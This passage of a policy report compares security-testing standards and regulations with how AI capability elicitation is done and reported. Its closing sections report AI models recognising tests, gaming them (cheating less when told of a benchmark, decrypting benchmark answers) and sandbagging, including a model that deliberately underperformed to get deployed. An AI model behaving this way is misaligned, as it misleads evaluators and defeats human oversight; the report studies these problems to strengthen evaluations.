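The same method applies to five "channels" through which somebody can reach an asset: people, physical premises, wireless signals, telecommunications and data networks. Testers treat each channel separately, and each direction of attack within it, because a server may be well protected from the internet but not from the office network. With two directions for each channel, a team that attacked only the data network from the internet has covered one of ten combinations, and its record should make that clear.

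ISECOM also separates "unknown" from "untested". A result is unknown if the testers tried and could not reach a conclusion, perhaps because the protection was too good. A target is untested if they never completed the test, for example because they ran out of time or the owner refused. Listing untested targets makes it harder to cheat by testing only the well-protected part of a system.

The standard report form, the Security Test Audit Report (STAR), lists 91 tasks in 17 groups, with space beside each task for comments and a completion status. The lead auditor signs the form. ISECOM can certify a test that covered only some of the tasks if the form shows which ones are incomplete and why.

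Two auditors could easily agree on which boxes are blank, but a completed box doesn't show how much effort went into the task. For example, a tester could spend ten minutes or ten days searching for novel ways around the system's protections and mark the task complete either way. Testers record the duration of the whole test on the form, but not the duration of each task.

The manual lists signs that testers may have skipped work, such as running different tests on similar targets, or running fewer tests or spending less time as the work goes on. An auditor could look for the same signs in elicitation logs. If evaluators made 50 attempts at each of the first ten tasks and five at each of the last ten, they should have to explain the drop.

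### How to calculate a rav

The STAR also reports the rav, a score for how well a system's controls balance its openings. A score of 100 means perfect balance, a lower score means too few controls and a higher one means more than the system needs. Three totals go into it:

- Porosity is the number of openings. Testers add up the visible targets, the points where an outsider can interact with them ("access") and the places where one target accepts interaction from another without checking it ("trust").
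- Controls come in ten classes, including authentication, confidentiality, alarms and indemnification (such as insurance). One control from each class balances one opening.
- Limitations are flaws, which also come in several classes. A vulnerability counts for more if more controls are missing.

ISECOM converts each total with a base-10 logarithm and squares the result:

- P = [log(1 + 100 × porosity)]²
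- C = [log(1 + 10 × controls)]²
- L = [log(1 + 100 × weighted limitations)]²
- Rav = 100 + C − P − L − (PC − PL + CL)/100

For example, one visible computer with one open port, where users log in with a password, has a porosity of 2 and one control, so P is 5.30 and C is 1.08. (This count leaves out the operating system's own replies to a scan, which would count as another access point.) If the testers find no flaws, L is zero and the rav is 95.7.

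Now suppose they find one vulnerability. Two openings require 20 controls and 19 are missing, so the vulnerability gets a weight of (2 + 19)/2 = 10.5. L rises to 9.13 and the rav falls to 87.0.

The same formula gives these scores for some variations:

| System | Rav |
|---|---|
| One computer with one open port, no controls and no known flaws | 94.7 |
| The same computer with a password login | 95.7 |
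| The same computer with a monitored access log instead of a login | 95.7 |
| The computer with a login and one vulnerability | 87.0 |
| 1,000 computers, each with one open port, a login and no known flaws | 83.4 |

A certified score above 90 earns a stamp of excellence. The computer with no controls would qualify unless the testers counted its missing password as a vulnerability.

### The vacuity critique

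In *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*, Martin Albrecht and Rikke Bjerg Jensen of Royal Holloway, University of London, argue that security is not a quantity that a system can have more or less of. They ask whether a computer with a flaw that requires physical access to exploit is more secure than a server that a flood of internet traffic could knock offline. Nobody can answer that without first stating what the system is for and who might attack it.

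Even if people could rank all systems by security, they could not necessarily add up the parts, just as they cannot add letters because the alphabet has an order. The rav gives equal weight to a login, which may keep an intruder out, and an access log, which may only show afterwards that one got in. The manual justifies this on the grounds that ten controls, one from each class, effectively close an opening. Albrecht and Jensen reply that this would not make each control worth a tenth of the whole, because the harm from a missing control depends on the threat.

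They call the rav empty because it gives experts no information that they have not already put into it. They do not mean that its results will often be absurd, but if it ranked an unpatched copy of Windows 7 above an up-to-date system built for security, experts would change the formula and keep their opinion of the two systems. An engineer who wants to raise the score has to go back to the underlying records, where a finding such as "Telnet is open" (an old, unencrypted login service is running) is more useful than any number.

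The critique also covers the manual's use of the word "trust". ISECOM wants to replace estimates of risk, which it considers biased, with trust metrics based on facts. But the manual uses "trust" to mean a connection between two machines, a dependence that could go wrong, and a person's decision to rely on someone.

The OSSTMM's rules for hiring staff use calculations that are easy to repeat, but they treat having colleagues as neighbours as a danger comparable to fraud. One rule divides an applicant's known criminal offences by the number of years since they turned 18, so a 50-year-old with one fraud conviction gets 1/32. Another divides the number of employees who live in the applicant's community by its population, so an applicant from a town of 5,000 that is home to 156 employees gets almost exactly the same figure.

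Leaving out threats also makes it impossible to judge whether a control is worth having. Ten controls on every opening might suit a bank's payment system but would be excessive for a public bus timetable. Attack potential and threat-led tests both start with the information about attackers that the rav leaves out.

Albrecht and Jensen based their critique on a close reading of the manual, not on an experiment, so it does not show that testers who use OSSTMM find fewer flaws. Some testers evidently find the manual useful. In a 2015 survey that Albrecht and Jensen cite, 10 of 32 testing firms said OSSTMM had influenced their methods, and six said the same of PTES.

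### ISECOM's case for a score

Wepfer and Herzog (2009), in *Security Testing by Methodology*, start from what clients ask after a test: how secure the system is, what the testers left out, how much it has improved and how it compares with other companies in the industry. They also argue that OSSTMM results are reproducible, which they consider unusual in penetration testing. Herzog (2010) reported that companies in four European countries were having their systems certified through ISECOM, partly to meet compliance requirements. Tortorelli (2020), in *A security metric*, used OSSTMM to develop a consistent and repeatable measure for critical infrastructure.

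Two testers who agree on the counts will get the same rav, which is an advantage over one consultant's opinion that a risk is "high". But testers could also agree on a number unrelated to security, so repeatability alone does not show that the rav measures security.

Comparing scores over time can be useful if the same team repeats the same tests on the same system. A fall from 95.7 to 87.0 then probably means that something has got worse. But if a different team did the second test, it may have searched harder and found the vulnerability that the first team missed. A team that overlooked the computer would calculate a score of 100. ISECOM admits that poor testing produces a bad rav and recommends repeated tests, but the formula includes no measure of effort.

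Comparisons between companies are harder to defend. According to the manual, a rav of 95 means the same for 1,000 computers as for ten, but one computer with a login scores 95.7 and 1,000 identical ones together score 83.4. The scoring is designed to give larger systems larger attack surfaces, but a client who sees only the two scores could easily conclude that the larger company protects its computers less well.

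The STAR's list of incomplete tasks is a much better answer to the client's question about what the testers left out, and none of the objections to the rav apply to it. This coverage record is worth keeping, but without the score. Albrecht and Jensen accept that OSSTMM without its distinctive ideas might be a functional, if somewhat outdated, checklist.

The objection to adding unlike things also applies to the attack potential score, but this score is easier to defend because it measures only how hard one working attack was to carry out. Its weights are still a matter of judgement, which is a good reason to publish the separate factors as well as the total.

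### One sheet for each suspected flaw

The flaw hypothesis method starts from the flaws that testers suspect instead of a fixed list of tasks. Weissman, who developed it, divides the work into generating, confirming, generalising and eliminating flaws.

The team begins by studying the system's design and brainstorming ways to attack it. Some of the best ideas come from past flaws in similar systems, unclear designs, and connections between two parts of a system. Connections are a good source because often nobody was responsible for designing them.

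The testers then rate each suspected flaw as high, medium or low, first for its likelihood and then for the damage it could do. They usually investigate only those ranked high or medium. They mostly read code and documents, since live tests take longer to prepare. Each tester spends at most a few days on a suspected flaw.

When the testers confirm a flaw, they look for its general cause. In one IBM operating system, they traced a simple coding error to a piece of code that programmers had used in many places, each of which had the same flaw.

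Weissman credits this kind of reasoning with the discovery of several classic attacks, including one that guesses a password one letter at a time. The computer compared the typed password with the stored one character by character, and it reacted differently if the comparison reached a part of memory that was not loaded. An attacker could place a guess so that only its first letter was in loaded memory, and so find out whether that letter was right before trying the second. An eight-letter password then took at most 208 guesses (8 × 26), instead of up to 209 billion.

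Finally, the team recommends repairs, or outside safeguards for flaws that the vendor cannot practically fix.

Each suspected flaw has its own one-page sheet with seven fields. Weissman gives a filled-in example, shown here in slightly simpler words:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem ID | SOCW-1 |
| Priority | High likelihood, high damage |
| Work needed | Low |
| Source | The manual for the system's administrators |
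| Vulnerability | The security officer's account may still have a password preset by the vendor |
| Attack strategy | Try typical passwords, such as "so" or the vendor's name |
| Assessment | Confirmed. The password was "ADMIN", and it gave the tester full privileges |

The assessment can also be "not confirmed", "partial success" or "not tried". The tester notes which approaches failed, so that colleagues do not repeat them, and whether the result came from a live test, an observation or reasoning alone. The team keeps the sheets for unchecked flaws, typically more than half of the total, with their priorities, so a reader can see whether the team skipped only unlikely flaws or some serious ones too.

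The sheets can contain only what the team thought of. Testers who know nothing about wireless networks will write no sheets about them, and nothing will appear to be missing. The STAR would show the wireless tasks as incomplete, but it would not show which attacks the testers considered under each completed task. A good record therefore needs both a fixed list of tasks and room for the testers' own ideas.

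### A log for elicitation

If a regulator created an "elicitation score" by awarding one point for each of ten techniques that evaluators tried, three weeks of fine-tuning would earn as much as a sentence telling the model to think carefully. Two teams could both score nine even if one had skipped fine-tuning and the other only a trivial change to the prompt. Weighting the techniques differently would not solve the problem, because a technique's value depends on the model, the task and the attacker. Developers would also have a reason to collect the easiest points first.

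A log avoids this by keeping the techniques separate. The sketch below adapts the flaw hypothesis sheet and adds the effort spent. Both entries are invented.

| No. | Suspected obstacle | Technique | Priority, set on 3 March | Work done | Result on practice tasks | Status and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The model loses track of long error messages | Show it only the last 20 lines of each message | High benefit, low cost | 2 engineer-days; 400 runs on 40 tasks; $10,000 | Success rate rose from 22% to 31% | Adopted for the final test |
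| 15 | The model has seen few complete network attacks | Fine-tune it on 500 worked solutions | High benefit, high cost | None | None | Not attempted, because the developer did not allow fine-tuning |

A rejected technique would have an entry like number 14, but with a result such as a rise from 22% to 23% and a note that the team dropped it. Entry 15 may matter most to a reader worried about stolen weights, because a thief would not need the developer's permission.

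An auditor could check several things in such a log:

- Every run on the developer's servers should belong to an entry.
- The team should have set each priority before the runs began. Otherwise it could mark an awkward technique as unpromising after seeing the results.
- Every technique with a high expected benefit should have a result or a specific reason for its absence. "Not enough time" is a weak reason if the team spent a week on low-priority ideas.

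Two auditors would mostly agree on these points, but they might still disagree about whether the team had thought of the right techniques. The log could therefore list the methods from a published catalogue first, then the evaluators' own ideas, and a second team could add whatever was missing.

Evaluators should reject fewer ideas without trying them than Weissman's testers did. A security tester can often rule out a suspected flaw by reading the code, but nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out most elicitation techniques, and a small trial usually takes little effort. Evaluators should normally reject a technique only after running it, except where it plainly doesn't apply, such as an image tool in a test that contains no images.

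The generalising step applies more directly to elicitation. If shortening error messages helps the model, it may also lose track of long web pages and manuals, and the team should open an entry for each.

A team could pad its log with trivial entries, for example by having an AI agent reword one prompt a thousand times overnight. If each suspected obstacle had a single entry listing all the variations tried, the padding would be easy to see, because a thousand rewordings aimed at the same obstacle would count as one idea.

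## Reports, supervision and sign-off

A log of every run is too long for most readers and may contain material that some of them should not see, so testers condense it into a report. Readers then have to trust the testers' account of their own work. The EU's rules for threat-led tests of financial firms reduce that need by having an official follow the test from start to finish and having the defenders write their own account of the attack.

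### Who knows about the test

Under DORA's technical standard, a control team inside the firm manages the test. The European Commission wants the team to be as small as possible, but senior enough to have access to the management board. Only the team, the board, the authority, the testers and the threat intelligence provider may know about the test, and they refer to it by a code name where they can.

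Nobody tells the defenders, known as the blue team, that the attack is a test, so they might call the police. The ECB therefore puts members of the control team at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, where they can quietly stop the alarm from spreading.

The authority appoints a test manager and at least one deputy. They approve the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, but they do not run the test and are not accountable for its results. The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the tested firm during the test, unless staff are scarce. A firm has more reason to hide an embarrassing problem from an official who could also penalise it.

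Supervisors still see the results despite this separation. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, which covers the largest banks, a bank's usual supervisory team comments on the scope of the test and later assesses the results and the repair plan.

### From notification to attack

The test begins when the authority notifies the firm. The firm first sends a project plan and contact details, then a scope document that its management body has approved. This document lists every critical function of the business, such as payments, with the reason for including or excluding each one. For each system in scope, the firm sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers such as changing a payment record.

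The intelligence provider then proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team chooses among them. The testers turn the chosen scenarios into an attack plan, which lists the permitted and prohibited techniques, their expected route to each flag and the leg-ups they might need.

The plan sets deadlines for the leg-ups too. If the testers have not entered the network by an agreed date, for example, the control team gives them a login and they move on to the next stage. Without a deadline, a bank could leave them stuck outside its firewall for most of the test. Any leg-up outside the plan, and any change to the flags or the timetable, needs approval from both the control team and the test managers.

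The regulation sets the following deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Firm sends its project plan and contact details | 3 months after notification |
| Firm sends the scope document | 6 months after notification |
| Provider gathers threat intelligence | None, but it typically takes about 4 weeks |
| Testers write the attack plan | None, but the ECB suggests 2 to 3 weeks |
| Testers attack and report progress every week | At least 12 weeks |
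| Testers submit their report | 4 weeks after the attack ends |
| Blue team submits its report | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
| Testers and blue team replay the attack | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
| Authority checks both reports | None |
| Firm submits a summary and a repair plan | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete |
| Authority issues an attestation | None |

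A firm that used all the time available and ran a 12-week attack would need about 63 weeks, plus time for the authority's own checks. That may be acceptable for a test that a bank repeats every three years, but an AI developer could release several models in the same period.

The authority has no deadline for checking the reports or issuing the attestation. An AI rule should set one, because a regulator that took three months to read two reports would delay a release without deciding to.

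### Two accounts of one attack

When the attack ends, the head of the control team tells the blue team that it was a test. The testers' report must cover their successes and their failures, including the flags they did not reach and the routes and techniques that did not work. It also lists every leg-up and every departure from the plan.

The blue team then goes through the attack step by step, listing what it detected and the log entries that prove it. Suppose the testers report copying files from a server in the sixth week, but the blue team finds no trace of it. The bank then needs to find out whether the testers are wrong or the copying wasn't recorded in its logs.

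Neither report has to state how many hours the testers worked. The test managers can judge this from the weekly updates, but someone who reads only the final reports cannot. An AI report based on these rules would need a separate line for effort.

In the replay, both sides review their actions together. The ECB wants them to discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time and resources. They then hold a joint exercise, called purple teaming, in which they can try attacks that did not fit into the original test. The ECB prefers that the testers leave their backdoors and other tools in place until these exercises are over, presumably so that both sides can examine the same systems.

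The replay and the blue team's report have the same ten-week deadline, but the Commission wants both reports to be available before the replay. In practice, the blue team must finish its report early.

For each weakness, the firm's repair plan gives the cause, the proposed remedy, who will be responsible for it, the expected completion date and what could happen if the firm does nothing. The regulation sets a deadline for submitting the plan, but none for completing the repairs.

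### What the attestation certifies

At the end, the authority gives the firm an attestation, a signed statement that the test met the requirements. Under the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), the DORA article on these tests, the attestation is meant to let authorities recognise each other's tests. A bank that operates in several countries can then avoid repeating the test for each country.

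The template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) records the dates, the functions in scope, any of those functions left untested, and the length of the attack in calendar days. It also records whether the firm used its own staff as testers and lists the documents the authority examined.

The sign-off document has no space for the number of flags the testers reached or the weaknesses they found, so its wording would be the same whether the testers reached every flag or none. The ECB says its tests do not end in a "pass or fail" and calls them "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". The authority examines the repair plan before signing, but does not certify that the bank has repaired anything.

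Even the dates on an attestation could mislead a careless reader, because the template counts the test from the notification letter to the delivery of the summary. An attestation might show a 14-month test when the attack took 84 days.

The form must also show whether the firm used an exception to hire testers who did not meet all the minimum qualifications. The regulation's annex and the ECB's template both cite Article 5(3) for this exception, but there is no Article 5(3). The exception is in Article 7(2). The ECB's guidance does explain what this line of the form is for.

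A firm can still lose its attestation through poor conduct. The ECB's examples include foul play, a breach of secrecy and testers who repeatedly fail to do their job. The test manager warns the firm first, if possible. For the largest banks, the ECB can also end the test and require a new one.

The authority reviews its own decisions, which is the weak point of this arrangement. It approves the scope, testers and plan, then certifies that the test met the rules. If the plan was too easy, the officials who approved it have little reason to say so a year later. The Commission sees this close involvement as an advantage because it lets the authority assess compliance at each stage. It refers to experience with TIBER-EU but gives no figures on whether supervised tests find more weaknesses.

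### Reports for managers and for engineers

According to the FAQ of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a testing standard that did not define the report "would be useless". The PTES *Reporting* section divides the report into two parts for different readers.

The executive summary is for the people who oversee security and anyone the findings could affect. It gives the purpose of the test, an overall risk rating, the main findings and a prioritised plan for repairs. It also distinguishes symptoms, such as a missing software update, from causes, such as the lack of any process for installing updates. If the client changed the objectives during the test, the summary must list the changes and refer to the letter that authorised them.

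The technical report is for the people who will repair the system. It names the testers and describes the scope, the methods and each step of the attack. It also covers the machines that the testers could not break into and the defences that worked.

PTES lists "strength of test" as an item in the technical introduction but does not define it. The executive summary has no equivalent item, so a manager who reads only the summary may learn that the risk is low without learning how hard the testers looked. PTES also suggests ending on a positive note, which is harmless in a consultant's letter to a client but a poor rule for a safety report.

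An AI report could use the same division if the summary stated the effort next to the result. Here is an invented example:

> The model solved 12 of 40 tasks. Three engineers worked for 22 days, spent $60,000 on computing and tried 14 techniques, including two fine-tuning runs. They tested a version without refusals. The score was still rising when the budget ran out.

This takes four sentences, and the last changes how a reader should understand the first. A longer technical report could then describe the 14 techniques.

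### System cards as elicitation reports

AI developers usually publish their test results in the system cards (also called model cards or model reports) that accompany new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that there is little consistency in which details these reports give. Readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, poor elicitation or safeguards that were active during the test.

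They give two examples from 2025. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI modified ProtocolQA, a published biology benchmark, by replacing the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. That may well have improved the test, but outsiders need full documentation of the change to interpret the score. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described a controlled trial of how much AI helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Such a trial can be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't examine how the company ran it.

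McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to develop STREAM, a reporting standard that initially covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Reviewers can use it to grade a published report, and developers can fill in its three-page template. STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was.

Under STREAM's three criteria for elicitation, a report should give the exact model version, the active safeguards (and any resulting changes to elicitation), and the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail". Two reviewers will easily agree on whether the report names a version but may disagree on what detail is sufficient, although STREAM includes model answers to reduce such disagreement.

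To help readers judge effort, the report should also state the number of runs, the uncertainty in the scores and the results under other test conditions. It should state how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before release, so that readers can tell if testing finished only the night before.

The next table compares STREAM's summary checklist with the two security formats.

| Information | DORA's reports | PTES report | STREAM checklist |
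|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Functions and systems, with reasons for exclusions | Assets and scope | Exact model version and active safeguards |
| Testers | Parties involved and any use of internal testers | Names and contact details | Graders and people in the human comparison, but not the elicitation team |
| Effort | Calendar days, in the attestation | "Strength of test", undefined | Number of runs |
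| Failed attempts | Routes, techniques and flags | Machines the testers could not break into | Results under other test conditions |
| Help given to testers | Every leg-up | No item | No item |
| Changes of plan | Every departure from the plan | Changed objectives, in the executive summary | Whether the developer registered in advance what would disprove its conclusions |

None of the three has an item for engineer-days. McCaslin and colleagues mention two other proposals that come closer. "Audit Cards" would report limits on resources such as computing and data, and a checklist for capability evaluations would have evaluators specify their computing budget. An elicitation standard could combine STREAM's items with those of both proposals and add the engineers' time and qualifications.

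*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard. Its results are a baseline for later reports but a poor guide to current practice, because developers have since replaced those models several times. A regulator could have two reviewers grade every new system card independently and publish both sets of grades. Frequent disagreement on one criterion would show that its wording needed revision.

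### Public and confidential versions

A report on elicitation can help somebody misuse a model, just as a penetration test report can help somebody attack a bank. The financial rules deal with this by giving different readers different versions. The firm keeps the full findings, and the authority can ask for copies that leave out sensitive information, such as machine names and network addresses, so it need not store a complete guide to attacking the bank. Other authorities may see the attestation and, if they have agreed to share results, the summary and repair plan. The ECB also encourages authorities to share anonymized lessons with the rest of the industry.

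The regulation does not require the firm to publish any of this. Secrecy is easier to justify for a bank than for an AI developer, because a bank can fix a weakness before many people learn of it. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall every copy, and anyone who uses the model or could be harmed by its misuse has an interest in the results.

As a compromise, STREAM lets an AI developer leave dangerous details out of the public report and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute. The public report then includes a statement from that third party.

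The statement's value depends on what it must contain. "We reviewed the methods and found them appropriate" is as vague as a rule requiring "adequate" effort. In a better statement, the reviewer would list the documents examined, as in the ECB's attestation, and answer fixed questions: how many techniques the evaluators tried, whether the logs match the reported effort, and which promising techniques the evaluators left out. The developer should have to disclose that it has no statement or publish the one it has in full, so that it can't quote only the favourable parts.

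Most information about effort is safe to publish. An attacker learns very little from the number of engineers, runs and days. Fine-tuning data, dangerous answers and prompts that defeat safeguards are much more useful to an attacker and belong in the confidential version. The danger of publishing methods is therefore a weak reason for leaving out the number of engineer-days.

The one exception is when the evaluators succeeded, because the amount of effort then shows how little time and money the attack takes. McCaslin and colleagues warn of "attention hazards", in which a report draws attention to something that malicious people might otherwise have overlooked. A statement that two engineers unlocked a dangerous skill in a weekend for $400 could have that effect even if it left out the method. Developers could publish effort in broad bands, such as "under $1,000". They should use the same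 bands for failed attempts, because if they gave exact figures only for failures, a band would reveal a success.

Developers may also call information dangerous when it is only commercially valuable or embarrassing. DORA's definition of sensitive information includes confidential business data, intellectual property and information that would help an attacker. An AI rule should keep these categories separate and require a reason for each omission. The third party could then check whether a paragraph withheld as dangerous was really a trade secret.

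### Who would supervise an elicitation test

Most of the roles in a bank test have a plausible equivalent:

| Role in a bank test | Task in an elicitation test | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | Arrange access, computing and staff | A few of the developer's employees who do not decide on the release |
| Test manager | Approve the plan and any changes, and read weekly progress reports | An official from the EU's AI Office or a national AI institute, with a deputy |
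| Intelligence provider | Describe the misuse actors | A security agency or outside specialists |
| Red team | Elicit the capability | Outside evaluators, working from the internal team's methods |
| Blue team | Write a second account from the server logs | The developer's engineers |
| Supervisor | Judge the risk and follow up on safeguards | Officials who did not manage the test |
| Signatory of the attestation | Confirm that the test met the rules | An official who did not approve the plan |

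The observer may be the most useful of these. Someone who reads weekly reports can object in the second week that the evaluators have tried only prompting, while there is still time to try fine-tuning. An auditor who arrives after the release can only record the omission. The AI Office plans a workshop on a similar role, that of evaluators who work inside developers. The observer would need enough technical skill to challenge the evaluators, as the Commission expects of its test managers, and few regulators have many people with that skill. Regulators could start by observing the tests that matter most for a release decision.

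An attestation would also carry over to AI testing, but developers would be tempted to advertise it as proof of safety. Its first line could state that it covers only how the test was conducted. Unlike the ECB's form, it should also state how much effort the test involved and list any of the observer's objections that the developer did not resolve.

The repair plan would become a plan for safeguards. If the model crossed a risk threshold, the developer would state which protections it would add, who was responsible for them and when they would be ready. The authority can accept a plan with future deadlines from a bank because the bank is already operating. An AI developer can delay the release of its model, so the regulator could require the most important safeguards to be working first.

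A replay would let the developer's engineers spot failures that better elicitation could have prevented. Suppose the model failed 28 of 40 tasks. During the replay, an engineer notices that in ten of the failed tasks, the test software cut off every command after 30 seconds. The evaluators remove the limit and rerun those ten tasks, and the model solves seven, raising its total from 12 to 19.

But the engineer's employer may prefer a score of 12. The developer should therefore have to state in writing, with a named engineer's signature, whether it knows of any change that would substantially raise the score. The evaluators should submit their own report before the replay, as testers do under DORA, and add the new results separately. Readers could then see both scores and what caused the difference, and the developer could not use the replay to soften the original findings.

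## Where the comparison with security testing fails

Penetration testers look for weaknesses that would let an attacker break into a network, whereas elicitation teams look for capabilities that would make a model useful to an attacker. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming and would work better if testers treated it as one. This is persuasive for attacks on an AI product, which has servers and databases as well as a model. It is less persuasive for elicitation, because measuring a model's ability in a subject such as chemistry has no equivalent in security testing.

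### One way in

A penetration test can succeed by finding a single way in. Weissman notes that an attacker needs only one flaw, while the vendor has to fix them all. A team that reports three flaws out of ten has still done useful work. An elicitation team, however, often has to support the claim that a model can't do something, and that claim is false if three methods fail but a fourth would work.

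But some security evaluations also have to support a negative claim. Weissman accepts that penetration testing can't prove a system flawless, but thinks it can put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an intruder would need. Common Criteria certificates are more exact because they specify the attack potential a product resists. The regulation behind the EU's version of the scheme (on EUR-Lex) defines each level by how much evaluation work is done to determine this resistance.

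A claim about a model could take the same form: "An attacker with one month, €1,000 and the skill to follow published recipes can get the model to solve at most 5 of these 20 tasks." This sets an upper limit for one kind of attacker, and evaluators can test it.

However, the evidence for such a limit would be weaker than in security testing. Testers under the Orange Book also searched the vendor's design documents for gaps, so failed attacks were only part of the evidence. No AI developer has a design document that explains why its model can't plan a cyberattack. Because the limit rests almost entirely on failed attempts, which have statistical weaknesses, it needs a wider safety margin than a smartcard's certificate does.

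The EU scheme also has a disclosure rule that AI regulators could copy. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) requires the public report on a certified product to describe the testing effort of both the developer and the evaluators, including its depth, which lets buyers see what testing supports the certificate.

### Models that recognise a test

Ordinary software behaves the same way for a tester as for a customer, unless a programmer has made it do otherwise. An AI model, however, may detect a test and could then deliberately underperform.

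Many models can already tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models which records of conversations and coding sessions were tests. Given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real session, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest, and all three companies have since released stronger models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

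Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act on what they recognise. Anthropic has looked for this by examining models' internal states during its automated audits. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collected the company's figures for the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
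|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting how the models' behaviour changed, or by how much. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by another LessWrong author, peralice (2026), reports a small experiment that gives one example of such a change. In a programming environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

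Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a false one. A model may therefore do badly because it has misunderstood the purpose of the test, without trying to hide anything.

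A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a public test of web research, then found and decrypted the answers. Evaluators should therefore read successful runs as well as failed ones.

Most of these findings are about how models behave, while elicitation is about what they can do. A model that cheats less when it expects a test has not necessarily hidden a skill. There is less evidence that models hide skills. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that in well-known sandbagging studies, researchers had given the models an instruction or a reason to underperform. In one study, a model whose goal was to advance mathematics learned that its developer would not deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. It did worse than usual and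 explained why in its written reasoning. This shows that models can sandbag, but not that they do so without such a prompt.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company had found no sandbagging, which is mildly reassuring. But a month earlier, it had reported that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of a test into words, so monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning could miss some cases.

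Evaluators can check with little effort whether a model scores differently on their test when it recognizes that it is being tested. They could run a sample of practice tasks in three versions: one that doesn't mention a test, one that accurately states what the test measures, and one disguised as ordinary work. They would then use the highest-scoring version for the main test and report all three scores.

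### Whether training recovers a hidden ability

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators can find and remove deliberate underperformance. A red team prepared two password-locked models that did badly on certain tests and three honest models. The red team could also train odd habits into any of the five, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the evaluators.

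A team of three or four evaluators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and mistaking all three honest models for sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

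The first phase lasted as long as one engineer working for 20 business days, the example given in the EU Code, so an auditor who counted only hours would have accepted it.

Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at identifying it. After training on a single correct demonstration of a test question, both sandbagging models recovered full performance. Some honest models also improved, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for elicitation, because evaluators don't need to know why a score was low. If one demonstration raises a model from 30% to 60%, the model can score 60%, whether it was hiding the ability or misunderstood the format.

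The kind of training mattered. Training the models on tests where they were not underperforming did not help, and neither did training them to stop refusing requests. An evaluator could therefore satisfy a rule requiring "at least one fine-tuning run" and still miss a hidden ability completely. The rule should require training on demonstrations of the same kind of task as the test, which an auditor could check by comparing the training examples with the test questions.

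Artificial locks may be easier to remove than real ones, and Taylor and colleagues used only one base model and questions with clear right answers. The demonstrations in the second phase came from a stronger model. Evaluators of the world's most capable model would not have a stronger one, so they would need human experts to write the demonstrations, and no expert could write one for a task that no human has completed.

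This objection is therefore more serious than the problem of upper limits. Fine-tuning partly answers it, and evaluators can also claim less. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends keeping tests that a model may recognise but restricting the conclusions drawn from them. For example, evaluators might replace "the model cannot do this" with "the model did not do this after training on 16 demonstrations, in a setting that it could probably identify as a test".

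### Abilities that developers cannot repair

When penetration testers find a flaw, the vendor usually fixes it and the testers check the repair. A dangerous ability in an AI model may be impossible to fix in this way because it is also useful. A model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software can help the bank repair them as well as help a thief exploit them, and a model that understands how viruses spread can help design a vaccine.

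A recital in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, and acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort.

Developers often restrict access to an ability instead of removing it from the model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card, explains that the two products are the same model, with classifiers (filters that screen for dangerous use) added to Fable. Someone who stole the weights would have the model without the filters.

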